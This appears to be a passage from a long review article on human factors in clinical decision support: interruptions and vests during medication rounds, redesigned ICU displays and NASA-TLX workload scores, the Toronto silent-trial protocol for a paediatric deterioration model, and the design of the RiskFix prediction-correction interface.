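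Nurses in the vest units wore the vest for 90 per cent of doses, so the trial was a fair test of it. They made errors in 7.1 per cent of doses, compared with 6.2 per cent in the other units, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interruptions affected 15 per cent of doses in the vest units and 21 per cent elsewhere, but a similar gap existed before anyone wore a vest. Of the vest-wearing nurses who answered a survey, 28 per cent thought the vest made people interrupt them more. Critical care units supplied only 195 of the doses, so the result comes almost entirely from other wards.

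The trial also gives little support to the association Westbrook's group found between interruptions and errors. Across both arms, nurses made errors in 6.9 per cent of interrupted doses and 6.5 per cent of uninterrupted doses.

An earlier trial in Adelaide did reduce interruptions. In *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced vests, staff and patient education, reminders and ways of diverting interruptions on four wards, and used four others as controls. Interruptions unrelated to the medication fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses. Compared with the control wards, the reduction was 15 per 100. Nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and only 48 per cent wanted the measures to become hospital policy.

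Even a successful measure of this kind may prevent few errors. Suppose that the 2010 association is entirely causal, so that each interruption raises clinical errors by 12.7 per cent. Removing 15 interruptions per 100 doses would then reduce errors by roughly

0.15 × 12.7 per cent ≈ 1.9 per cent.

If a quarter of doses contain a clinical error, as in the 2010 study, that reduction is about half an error per 100 doses. Berdot and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 45 per cent reduction, so it had no realistic chance of detecting an effect this small. The trial's result is evidence against vests being a major safety measure, but it does not settle whether interruptions do some harm.

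*Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a study with more favourable results, in which vests cut interruptions by 75 per cent and medication errors by 66 per cent. That study compared the same place before and after the vests were introduced, and Berdot and colleagues note that other factors also influenced its result. Staff may also not wear the vest. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a neonatal intensive care study, adherence was 4.8 per cent.

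The larger objection to removing interruptions is that some of them are urgent. An emergency physician needs to see an electrocardiogram that shows a heart attack, even in the middle of another task. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which patients said that nurses' vests had discouraged them from raising urgent matters. Helping people cope with interruptions avoids this problem. In the chemotherapy simulation, Prakash and colleagues kept interrupting the nurses but gave them aids designed with users' help. The number who made errors when checking the volume in a syringe fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19, which is still more than half.

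### Timing, length and relevance

Software designers can decide when their product interrupts clinicians. In the eye-tracking study, finishing a step before responding to an interruption shortened the resumption lag only for documentation, which nurses did entirely on a computer. Software can detect when someone is typing, so it could hold a routine alert until they complete the entry. It could also avoid nested interruptions by not opening a second alert on top of the first.

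Many risk alerts can be delayed longer than monitor alarms. For example, a warning that a patient may deteriorate within 12 hours is almost as useful half a minute later.

Designers also have some control over how long an interruption lasts. An alert that shows the patient, the score, the time of the score and the measurements behind it may let nurses respond where they are. If they have to log in at a workstation across the room, the interruption is longer and they have to change location, the two factors that slowed nurses' return to their work.

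The relevance of interruptions is harder to control. Initially, 88 per cent of interruptions in Adelaide were unrelated to the medication the nurse was giving, but some may have been very important for another patient. Software can limit an alert to the staff responsible for the patient, but it usually cannot detect whether the nurse is doing something more important.

An interface can let clinicians decide when to respond to an alert. *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions* describes an experiment in which participants working on their own task could accept or reject questions from a simulated nurse. The nurse could not progress with that patient until the participant accepted, so it either moved to another patient or repeated the question every 11 seconds. An alert that clinicians can postpone needs a similar rule for when to return, because one that returns too soon will interrupt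 them several times instead of once.

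## Redesigned intensive care screens and measured workload

To judge a risk score, a clinician has to find the relevant measurements in an electronic record that may hold a thousand or more data points for one intensive care patient. Since about 2011, researchers have tested displays that select the most useful data and arrange them on one screen. Clinicians usually work faster with these displays and often find the work easier, but the evidence that they make fewer mistakes is weaker.

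### The Mayo Clinic experiments

In a classic 2011 experiment, Ahmed and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota compared a standard electronic record with a display built around what intensive care clinicians need to know. The new display grouped the data by body system and showed a median of 102 data points per patient, against 1,008 in the standard record.

Twenty critical care physicians used both screens, reviewing four patients on each. The researchers told them that the patient was actively bleeding and gave them clinical questions to answer from the record. Afterwards the physicians rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

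The median workload score was 58 with the standard record and 38.8 with the new display. The median number of errors per physician fell from 2 to 0.5. Physicians took 145 seconds on the first patient with the standard record and 93 with the new display. On the fourth patient, they took 112 seconds with the standard record and 54 with the new display. The difference stayed at about a minute for all four patients, so a little practice did not reduce it.

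Workload, time and errors all fell, which is encouraging. But the new display both removed data and rearranged the rest, so it is unclear from the experiment which change helped. Bleeding is also a well-defined problem, so designers can predict what a doctor will look up. Leaving out nine-tenths of the record is riskier when nobody yet knows what is wrong with the patient.

The display, by then called AWARE, went into four working intensive care units in 2012. *The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer* (2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which units switch to the new system one after another and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Observers timed how long staff spent gathering data before morning rounds. The time fell from 12 minutes per patient to 9, and staff found the task less mentally demanding. This saving of a quarter was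 smaller than the third to a half saved in the experiment, but someone preparing ten patients would still save half an hour. The trial's main outcome was time, which does not measure whether staff missed less information.

A later Mayo display covers a whole unit. Herasevich, Pinevich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Digital Health Strategy*, had 20 clinicians use live patient data in quiet offices away from the wards. The clinicians used Epic, a widely used commercial electronic record, alone in one condition and together with the new display in the other. They first had to find the patients with failing organs in a unit of seven to ten beds, then answer questions about four individual patients, such as whether one was ready to try breathing without the ventilator.

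The new display helped clinicians decide whom to look at by cutting the time they took to scan the unit from about nine minutes to three. It did not speed up their assessment of the four patients, and may have slowed it slightly. Their workload score fell by 22.6 points, a larger drop than in 2011. However, Herasevich and colleagues could not establish that errors fell. They estimated a 32 per cent reduction in the odds of more errors, but the confidence interval ran from a 64 per cent reduction to a 30 per cent increase.

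### How typical the results are

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies that compared new patient monitor displays with conventional ones. With the new displays, clinicians detected or responded to problems faster in 12 studies, and were more accurate or treated patients more efficiently in 10.

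The design of some of these comparisons favoured the new display. In one study, every participant used the old display first, so they had already practised when they used the new one. In another, the comparison group had to switch between four screens on a single monitor, although real operating rooms show that information side by side. Many of the participants were anaesthetists looking after simulated patients, and several studies gave them only about 15 minutes of training.

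Redesigned screens reduced workload less reliably than they reduced the time taken to detect and treat problems. In one simulation, anaesthetists detected and treated a failing blood supply to the heart sooner when the screen included a picture of the circulation, but their NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. In another, a picture of the lungs lowered workload and sped up the treatment of two of five breathing problems. For two of the others, anaesthetists using the picture made more wrong diagnoses, though the difference could have been due to chance.

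Clinicians may also dislike a display that helps them. Andrade and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16 intensive care nurses decided which of two patients needed attention first. The nurses were faster and more accurate with two new displays, but nine of them preferred the conventional monitor. Fifteen physicians who did the same task also decided better and faster with the new displays, and 14 of them preferred one of these displays. The physicians' workload scores did not change significantly.

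A display can do well in a short test and still go largely unused. One commercial anaesthesia machine could show six readings as a hexagon that lost its regular shape when a reading became abnormal. Trainees noticed changes sooner with the hexagon than with plain numbers, but the manufacturer dropped it from the next model because few customers used it. A serious change in one reading could also be harder to see than a serious change in another, because the designers had to scale the readings differently to make a healthy patient's hexagon regular.

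### AICare, an interactive prediction tool

These displays mostly organise measurements. A prediction is one more thing for the clinician to judge, and a well-arranged screen might encourage people either to examine it or to accept it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a screen that shows predictions, with 16 clinicians at three hospital sites in China. Thirteen worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics.

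None of the cases came from intensive care. The nephrology staff estimated whether patients on long-term dialysis would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby. AICare's predictions change from one clinic visit to the next, not from minute to minute, and the clinicians worked through the cases undisturbed in a quiet office.

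AICare draws the patient's risk as a curve over time. Clinicians can point at any visit to see the measurements behind the score, or open a list of the factors that influenced it most. A language model adds a short written summary with advice. Each clinician assessed five cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the same patient data without predictions. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the layout.

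| Measure | Clinicians | Static summary | AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Time per case, senior clinicians | 9 | 114 s | 132 s |
| Time per case, junior clinicians | 3 | 111 s | 75 s |
| Correct assessments, senior clinicians | 5 | 56% | 80% |
| Correct assessments, junior clinicians | 3 | 73% | 60% |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant. Junior clinicians worked about a third faster with AICare, while senior clinicians took 18 seconds longer. Screen recordings suggest the senior clinicians spent the extra time checking the model. They pointed at the risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors and moved between the patient's history and current results about four times as often.

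The study included far too few assessments to establish that the juniors saved time by checking less and made more mistakes as a result, a danger that Zhu and colleagues themselves warn of. Three juniors with five cases each made 15 assessments per condition, so the fall in accuracy from 73 to 60 per cent is a fall from 11 correct answers to 9. It is also unclear how junior they were. The study defines juniors as having up to five years' experience, but the list of participants includes only one such person at the hospital that supplied the accuracy figures.

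Interviews with the clinicians show some of what checking involved. One chief physician lost trust when the written summary listed a digestive disease that the patient's record marked as absent. An attending physician was surprised by the weight the model gave to sodium and a hormone, and said it would prompt a search of the medical literature. Several clinicians complained that the risk curve became messy when they overlaid many measurements, although they needed those measurements to test the curve.

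### What intensive care staff ask for

Intensive care staff have asked for some of the same features. In *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) showed mock-ups of a risk display to ten intensive care clinicians at a large hospital in the south-eastern United States. The planned system would predict deterioration and delirium (acute confusion) from medical records, wearable sensors, cameras and room sensors.

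The clinicians wanted a summary they could expand for detail, with graphs of how the patient had changed. They cared more about changes in a score than about its level, since every patient in intensive care is at high risk. They also wanted alerts to go to whoever could act on them. For example, an attending physician did not want alerts about noise around a confused patient, because a nurse can reduce it. Most said they would look at the scores and graphs only about once a day, which does not suit a model that updates continuously.

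One clinician interviewed for *Be Really Careful about That*, a study of displays for deterioration scores, would give less attention to a high but falling score than to one that was getting worse. Participants also suggested greying out old laboratory results and warned against colours that clash with those in the existing record.

The cardiothoracic staff whom Barry and colleagues interviewed already rank alarms by colour and sound. Red alarms are loud and rapid and lead to a call or a conversation. Yellow alarms are quieter, and blue ones often need no communication. A new risk display would have to fit this scheme. If it used blue for low risk, for instance, staff might mistake it for the blue alarm for a loose sensor.

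Above all, these staff wanted predictions they could not have made themselves. "I'd have to see it out-think me," one nursing coordinator said. The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool, but staff rarely used it because they thought their own judgement was at least as good. The confidence they wanted before an alert ranged from 75 per cent to almost 100 per cent. If they meant positive predictive value, few models could meet these thresholds when deterioration is rare.

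Staff told Barry and colleagues that they would lose trust in a system that predicted what they already knew, but also in one that contradicted their judgement. Better graphics cannot remove this difficulty. A prediction that a clinician could not have made will often look wrong at first, and to have good reason to accept it, the clinician needs to examine evidence such as the trend, the main factors behind the score and the age of the data.

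Showing the original measurements beside the score is a simple way to give clinicians some of that evidence. For *Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design*, Helman, Terry and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 23 intensive care clinicians about a screen that displays forecasts of instability. One physician liked having heart rate and blood pressure on the screen because clinicians could use them to check a forecast that seemed wrong. Others found the screen busy. The researchers moved the trends to the left, where people start reading, and removed some symbols.

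Barry et al. and Davidson et al. both favour a simple main view with details on demand. This reduces clutter, but it makes checking optional. If the pattern in the AICare recordings holds more widely, less experienced staff will open the details less often than their colleagues. Designers should therefore show the evidence clinicians need most often, probably the recent trend and the age of the data, in the main view.

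These preferences don't prove that a design works, since some nurses made better decisions with a display they disliked. Davidson and colleagues spoke to only one nurse, and several of their participants were already interested in AI research. Barry and colleagues interviewed staff in November 2023 without showing them a prototype, so staff had to imagine the system they were describing.

### What a lower workload score means

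The NASA-TLX asks people to rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the "raw" version, which Zhu and colleagues used, the score is the plain average:

workload = (mental + physical + time + effort + frustration + performance) / 6.

AICare lowered this average by 5.9 points, or about 36 points summed over the six ratings. The average would fall by about the same amount if clinicians rated everything about 6 points lower or rated only frustration about 36 points lower, so it cannot show on its own whether a screen made thinking easier or was merely less annoying.

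The NASA-TLX questionnaire is best at comparing two ways of doing the same task. Its scores mean little when compared across different tasks. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* found a median score of 34 among staff resuscitating newborns, lower than the 38.8 that Mayo physicians gave for looking up data on the improved screen, but this doesn't show that resuscitation is easier. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, call the NASA-TLX the most widely accepted measure of perceived workload, but note that few studies have tested its validity in health care.

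Workload scores can also miss differences that matter. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, physicians worked through simulated cases on either a standard or an improved electronic record. Their workload scores were 53 and 49 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they took almost identical times. But physicians using the standard record scored 68 per cent for performance, compared with 98 per cent for those using the improved one. They also blinked less often, which the researchers took as a sign of higher mental load. Because workload scores can miss such differences, *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a plan for a further study, proposes to combine eye tracking with objective measures of patient safety.

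For a screen that shows predictions, the greater worry is that the workload score may fall because clinicians have stopped asking whether the model has overlooked something. The score also falls when the display makes a recent blood result easier to find, so a lower score alone can't distinguish the two. The performance rating adds to the problem because people judge their own success. A clinician who confidently accepts a wrong prediction will report having done well, which lowers the workload score further.

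Researchers therefore need to pair a workload score with a more specific measure of errors than overall accuracy. In the AICare accuracy test, the model was right on eight of the ten nephrology cases. A clinician who copied it every time would have scored 80 per cent over the full set, the same as the senior clinicians' average on the cases they assessed with its help. The senior clinicians almost certainly did more than copy, given how much they examined the data, but researchers cannot tell this from accuracy alone. To find out whether a screen helps people check predictions, researchers have to count how often clinicians accept the model's wrong predictions and, separately, how often they reject its correct ones.

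## The Toronto silent trial: recording the clinician's estimate before showing the model's

Researchers can't count how often clinicians accept wrong predictions unless they know which predictions were wrong, and hospital records rarely show whether a predicted risk of deterioration was right. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) propose asking clinicians at the bedside for their own estimate of the risk before the model's score can sway them. They designed their trial for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their paper is a protocol, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. A children's hospital in Philadelphia has since begun using a comparable model that predicts deterioration in real time, which Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe in *P-WIN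 deployment*.

### Why the trial needs expert judgement

The Toronto model uses the last ten minutes of ten signals from the bedside monitors and updates its estimate every minute. Most signals, such as heart rate and oxygen level, arrive every five seconds, but blood pressure readings come from a cuff and may be up to an hour apart. The model also receives a record of which values were measured and which the software filled in.

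The researchers trained the model on cardiac arrests as a stand-in for general deterioration. But children can get much worse without arresting, and checking the model's warnings against arrest records would count a correct warning about such a child as a false alarm. On stored data, the model's scores for children about to go on a heart-lung machine differed clearly from its scores for the unit as a whole. This suggests that the model picks up more than arrests, but doesn't show whether a particular score was right when it appeared.

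A silent trial runs a model on live patients while keeping its output from the people treating them. *The silent trial* (2022), from the same hospital, describes a failure that such a trial caught in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an area under the curve of 0.90 on stored data but only 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance, because it was flagging every kidney. The main cause was the image file format. After the researchers saved the new images in the old format, the area under the curve rose to about 0.85.

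Those researchers could check the model's predictions without asking anyone at the bedside, because they could see whether each infant later had surgery. The intensive care model has no such outcome to compare with, so Tonekaboni and colleagues hide its scores only from the team treating the child. Other clinicians, called evaluators, see the scores and judge them.

In *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) discuss a planned silent trial of a mortality score in Singapore. They warn that if staff act on a wrong prediction, they can make it come true. For example, a patient wrongly scored as hopeless may get less treatment and die. A silent trial prevents this because staff don't see the score. But successful treatment can still make a correct warning look like a false alarm, so someone has to record an opinion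 at the time of the warning.

The evaluator's opinion can also be wrong. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), four clinicians predicted outcomes for intensive care patients, first alone and then with a model. The paper scores them by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Working alone, two of the clinicians scored 0.2 and 0.4 for kidney failure, and 0.6 and 0.5 for the need for a ventilator. With the model, both improved on all four outcomes, by 0.1 to 0.3. So a Toronto evaluator's disagreement with the model is a reason to look into the case, and shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake.

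### The workflow at the bedside

Each bed has its own QR code. The evaluator walks to the bed and scans the code with a tablet to open that patient's record. This makes it hard to annotate the wrong patient and stops evaluators from judging a child they haven't looked at.

Next, the evaluator drags a marker to a broad risk category. The model's scores stay hidden until then, which guards against anchoring. Hiding the scores also produces labels for quiet hours, because the evaluator has to choose a category before knowing whether the score is high. The protocol doesn't specify a time horizon for the risk, so an evaluator who is thinking about the next hour may disagree with a score that covers a longer period, and both may be right.

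The tablet then reveals the model's estimates as a trend, so that the evaluator does not mistake a sudden jump for a steady climb.

If the latest estimate looks wrong, the evaluator drags it to a more sensible category, which records their doubt as a timestamped label. Only the latest estimate can be moved, so nobody can revise earlier ones with hindsight.

Finally, the evaluator types a reason, so that the data scientists have an explanation for any disagreement. Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to use these comments to find out which complications the model tends to miss. Evaluators can start writing before they move the point, so they do not have to remember their reasons. A new score may still arrive while they are typing, which RiskFix later addressed by pausing the stream.

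Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to measure the model's performance against the corrected point, which the evaluator enters after seeing the model's trend. This will probably overstate the model's performance, because the corrected estimate is no longer independent of the model. Suppose an evaluator first rates a child's risk as "low", sees that the model rates it as "high", and settles on "medium". The model was two categories away from the evaluator's own judgement, but the analysis will record a gap of one. The corrected estimate may well be better if the trend revealed something the evaluator had overlooked, but the first estimate would be a fairer basis for measuring the model's performance.

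The researchers keep both estimates and will use the shift between them to measure how much the prediction influenced the evaluator, much as other experiments measure how much advice people take. The shift can't show whether the evaluator learned something or merely moved closer to the model's estimate, but the comment might.

Even the estimate an evaluator records before seeing the model's is fully blind only on their first visit to a patient. An evaluator who returns two hours later may remember the trend, and the software also lets evaluators read colleagues' comments on earlier predictions.

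### Evaluators who are not treating the patient

The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but have no direct responsibility for patients while they take part. They volunteer after a meeting where the researchers explain the model, and they receive compensation. Watching for children at risk is already part of their job, so Tonekaboni and colleagues expect the study to add little work.

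This arrangement keeps the scores out of treatment. It also allows a high score to be held back during the trial until the evaluator has recorded a label it hasn't influenced, because nobody treating the child is waiting for the score. But an evaluator may see a high score, agree with it, and realise that the treating team has noticed nothing. The protocol has no rule on whether the evaluator should then alert the team, which would break the trial's silence but could prevent harm to the child.

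The arrangement also removes most of the difficulty of checking. Evaluators are not preparing drugs or answering alarms as they work, and their mistakes have little consequence for them. At the bedside, a nurse who believes a false warning may call a surgeon out of an operation unnecessarily, and dismissing a true one may lead to the child's death. These consequences probably affect how readily people believe a score. The trial can therefore show whether clinicians with time to think find the predictions sensible, but not how well a nurse would check them nine hours into a shift.

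Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to run the trial for six months, partly to catch rare events and see whether the model gets worse over time. With about 200 new patients a month, the evaluators' annotations could cover up to about 1,200 children. The researchers also want to compare the model's performance between age groups and between patients with different first languages.

Although 1,200 patients is a lot for a trial of this kind, the evaluators will see only a small fraction of the model's output. With all 42 beds occupied, a model that updates every minute makes 42 × 1,440 = 60,480 predictions a day, or about 11 million in six months. If the evaluators together managed 100 checks a day, they would check about one prediction in 600. If they mostly visit children who already worry them, they will learn little from the labels about the children nobody is worried about, so a randomly ordered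 list of beds would be safer.

### The age of the score

An evaluator standing at the bed is still comparing the child with a slightly old score, because software has to collect the measurements, clean them and align them in time before the model can use them. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested this pipeline on 11 signals from the unit. The median delay was 4.61 seconds and the 90th percentile was 64.27 seconds, so one delay in ten was longer than the interval between two of the model's updates. The test timed only the data preparation, and the model's own computing time would add to the delay.

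A score also stays on the screen until the next one replaces it. The age of the newest data behind it is

age = pipeline delay + time since the last update.

Just before an update, that comes to about 65 seconds with the median delay and a little over two minutes with the 90th-percentile delay.

A two-minute delay matters a good deal to someone deciding whether the score fits the child, though it hardly matters for a warning that looks hours ahead. Suppose a child's oxygen level drops while a nurse clears the airway, then recovers within a minute. An evaluator who arrives just afterwards sees a calm, pink child and a rising score, and marks the score as wrong, although it was a fair reading of the data the model had. The model reads ten minutes of data at a time, so the dip may keep affecting its scores for several more minutes. The opposite case is more dangerous once staff rely on the display,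 because a child can turn grey while the score stays low for another minute or two.

The screen should therefore show the time of the latest measurement beside the score. In the analysis, researchers should pair each estimate with the score computed from data from the same moment, even if that score reached the screen later.

### Judging first or seeing the advice at once

In the Toronto trial, clinicians record their estimate first to keep the model's estimate from influencing the labels. Whether this order would also help clinicians once a model is in everyday use is a separate question, and the experiments comparing estimates made before and after seeing the model's come from outside intensive care.

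Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after entering their own. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, had 36 ultrasound specialists read fetal brain scans without AI, with the AI's answers shown from the start, and with those answers shown only after their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians work through written cases with a language model that gave its diagnosis either before or after theirs.

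| Experiment | Accuracy, judging first | Accuracy, advice first or at once | Time, judging first | Time, advice first or at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 90% | 91% | about 190 s | about 190 s |
| Lin and colleagues | 82% | 80% | 11 s | 7 s |
| Everett and colleagues | 82% | 85% | 688 s | 631 s |

The order made little difference to overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues had decided beforehand that a gap of less than three points would not matter. Everett and colleagues' trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points, though physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

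In both Everett's and Fogliato's experiments, the AI alone did at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so anything that made them agree with it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. A fairer test of checking separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, as Fogliato and colleagues did for the findings on which experts seldom disagree. Radiologists who made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer were less influenced by it, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, they were correct 94 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for those who saw its answer at once. When it was wrong, they were correct 66 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent.

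Taken at face value, these figures imply a break-even point. If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, judging first gains 4 points in those cases and loses 2 in the rest, so it pays only if

4w > 2(1 − w), that is, if w is more than one third.

The differences are too imprecise to apply as numbers to a hospital unit, but the reasoning still applies. Most alerts for a rare event are false, so it could help if clinicians made their own estimate before seeing the model's. The long runs of low scores between alerts are nearly always right, so estimating first would take extra time and might slightly lower accuracy.

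*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* gives the rule more support. Physicians who received the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis were the most accurate, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect than those who saw it from the start. They also worked through the clinical information more thoroughly. However, the participants thought aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a ward.

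Judging first can also entrench a first opinion. Fogliato's radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, and kept about 95 per cent of those that conflicted with it. They found the advice less useful than the other group did, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians who diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, found that judging first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could worsen performance in difficult ones. It attributes this to senior experts resisting a machine that contradicts a judgement they have already made.

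The physicians in Everett's study were more willing to change their minds, possibly because the language model set the two opinions side by side and criticised each. After seeing the advice, they improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The physicians also influenced the model, which received their answers along with the case. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent when the model answered first. The Toronto model uses only monitor signals, so an evaluator's estimate cannot influence its next score.

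People who commit to an answer first can still be misled by bad advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists answered unaided and then again with an AI's help. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.

The evidence on time is patchy. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung scans and estimated that, compared with unaided reading, reading took 78 seconds longer when radiologists saw the AI's marks after their own first reading and 11 seconds less when the marks were visible from the start. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval around the 11-second saving ran from 499 seconds faster to 476 seconds slower. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence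 Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* found two studies that compared the orders directly. Radiologists who read the scan first detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules, but the review still describes simultaneous display as more practical because it saves time. Of Lin's specialists, 61 per cent preferred to see the advice immediately, but that majority could be due to chance.

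Taking a few extra seconds to record an estimate before seeing the model's would not rule out the practice in intensive care. The assessment itself is the greater burden, because a busy nurse cannot repeat it for every update. Hiding a high score until someone has entered an estimate would also be dangerous. Recording an estimate first fits better when clinicians assess the patient anyway, such as at the start of a shift or during the morning round. They could enter it then, before opening the trend, while urgent scores still appeared immediately.

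## RiskFix: pausing the prediction stream while a clinician writes

An evaluator in the Toronto trial who disagrees with a score has to type a reason, and the model keeps producing new scores in the meantime. Morgenshtern and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the Toronto protocol, addressed this in RiskFix, an open-source package they published a year later, which stops adding new predictions to the screen while a clinician is writing a comment. They mention the pause in only one sentence, in a figure caption, which says it is meant to avoid bias and distraction. The pause also affects which labels reach the data scientists, and it leaves the clinician looking at old predictions while the patient may be getting worse.

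### Two flows and four requirements

The model sends predictions to the clinician, and the clinician sends corrections and comments to the data scientists. Too much information in either direction overwhelms the clinician, while too little leaves one side without the context it needs. Morgenshtern and colleagues derive four requirements from this, two for each direction.

| What the design must get right | What RiskFix does |
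|---|---|
| How the screen presents the model's output | Line chart with three risk categories |
| How recent the predictions are, and how often they update | Ten points covering five minutes, one per 30 seconds |
| How clinicians give feedback | Drag a point to another category; type or handwrite a comment |
| When clinicians give feedback | Correct only the newest point; comment at any time; silence counts as agreement |

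Almost any careful design could claim to meet these requirements, so the particular choices matter more.

### Ten points and three categories

RiskFix uses an ordinary line chart because most people can already read one. It spaces the points 30 seconds apart, the time clinicians estimated it takes to evaluate a patient.

The meaning of a point depends on how the data scientist combines the scores behind it. Suppose a model produces a score every five seconds, and the six scores behind one point are 0.2 four times and then 0.9 twice. The newest score is 0.9, but the average is only 0.43. Averaging delays the rise by 30 seconds if the patient really is getting worse, but it prevents a false jump if a loose sensor caused the two high scores. Clinicians need to know which method is in use, since the same point could mean "high right now" or "high on average over the last half minute". A model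 that updates only once a minute, like the one in the Toronto protocol, would have no new score for every second point.

Some evidence from outside medicine favours slowing a stream down. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, found that undergraduates who received feedback more often focused too much on the latest data and compared different periods less well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* reports that frequent information harmed their decisions most when the data fluctuated a lot at random. Bedside signals fluctuate a great deal. But a nurse can also look at the patient, so the study only loosely supports a slower refresh and cannot show that 30 seconds is the right interval.

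RiskFix then rounds each combined score to low (plotted at 0), medium (0.5) or high (1). This suits a clinician who has only a few seconds to judge, but it distorts changes. If the software rounds to the nearest level, the boundaries lie at 0.25 and 0.75. A rise from 0.74 to 0.76 then appears as a jump from medium to high, while a rise from 0.26 to 0.74 does not show. If a score hovers around 0.75 and each point is equally likely to fall on either side, the line will jump between medium and high four or five times in a five-minute window, although the patient's risk has hardly changed.

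Together, the rounding and the short window can also hide a steady rise in the score. Suppose a child's score rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over an hour. The line crosses a boundary only twice, and each crossing stays on the screen for about five minutes. The chart shows a flat line for the other 50 minutes, so a clinician who glances at it at a random moment has about a five in six chance of seeing no change.

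RiskFix shades the background behind the line to convey that the predictions are finer than three levels. Every point still sits on a level, so the shading cannot show whether a "medium" is about to become a "high". Printing the unrounded score beside the newest point would show this. A designer could reduce the flicker by requiring a score to pass 0.80 before the line moves up to high, and to fall below 0.70 before it moves back. A second chart covering several hours would reveal the slow climb.

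The boundaries also have to suit the model. If one child in a hundred has a cardiac arrest within the period a prediction covers, an accurate score of 0.2 means twenty times the usual risk, yet the chart would show it as low. The published package has no simple setting for moving the boundaries, so a hospital would have to edit the source code or rescale the scores before charting them.

### Correcting the newest point

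The chart has a dashed line for the clinician's assessment, which starts on top of the model's solid line. To disagree, the clinician drags the newest point of the dashed line to another category. This starting position is an anchor, because the clinician has to move away from the model's answer to express a different one. RiskFix can ask for the clinician's own estimate before revealing the chart, as in the Toronto trial, but that addresses anchoring only at the start of a visit.

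Like the Toronto protocol, RiskFix locks earlier points so that clinicians can't revise them in hindsight, but the lock also makes mistakes permanent. A clinician who puts a point in the wrong category has at most 30 seconds to notice and fix it, and after that can only add a comment explaining the mistake. Comments have no time limit and can also record general observations. Recent comments appear beside the chart.

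A chart that moves every 30 seconds can also make clinicians grab the wrong point. Schmid, Malacria and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction Interferences*, asked 16 people to click on targets with a mouse and to hold back if the target turned red. When it turned red about 350 milliseconds before the expected click, they failed to stop half the time. If a clinician reaches for a point at a random moment in a 30-second cycle, the chance that the chart shifts too late for them to stop is roughly

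0.35 / 30 ≈ 1.2 per cent.

Such slips are rare, and a finger on a tablet may behave differently from a mouse. But the clinician may not notice the slip, and the data scientist would then receive a correction for the wrong score. Schmid and colleagues suggest holding back an update until the pointer has left the area, and showing a subtle sign that an update is waiting. *GUI Behaviors to Minimize Pointing-based Interaction Interferences* (Loizeau, Malacria and Nancel, 2024) reports that simple rules like this reduced one common kind of mistaken click and made users less frustrated.

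### A 90-second comment

Writing takes much longer than dragging, so updates will arrive before the clinician finishes. Suppose the newest point, at 10:40:00, is high. A clinician has just seen a colleague clear the child's airway and thinks the score reflects a brief dip in oxygen. The clinician drags the point to low and spends 90 seconds typing the reason, while the model's predictions stay high.

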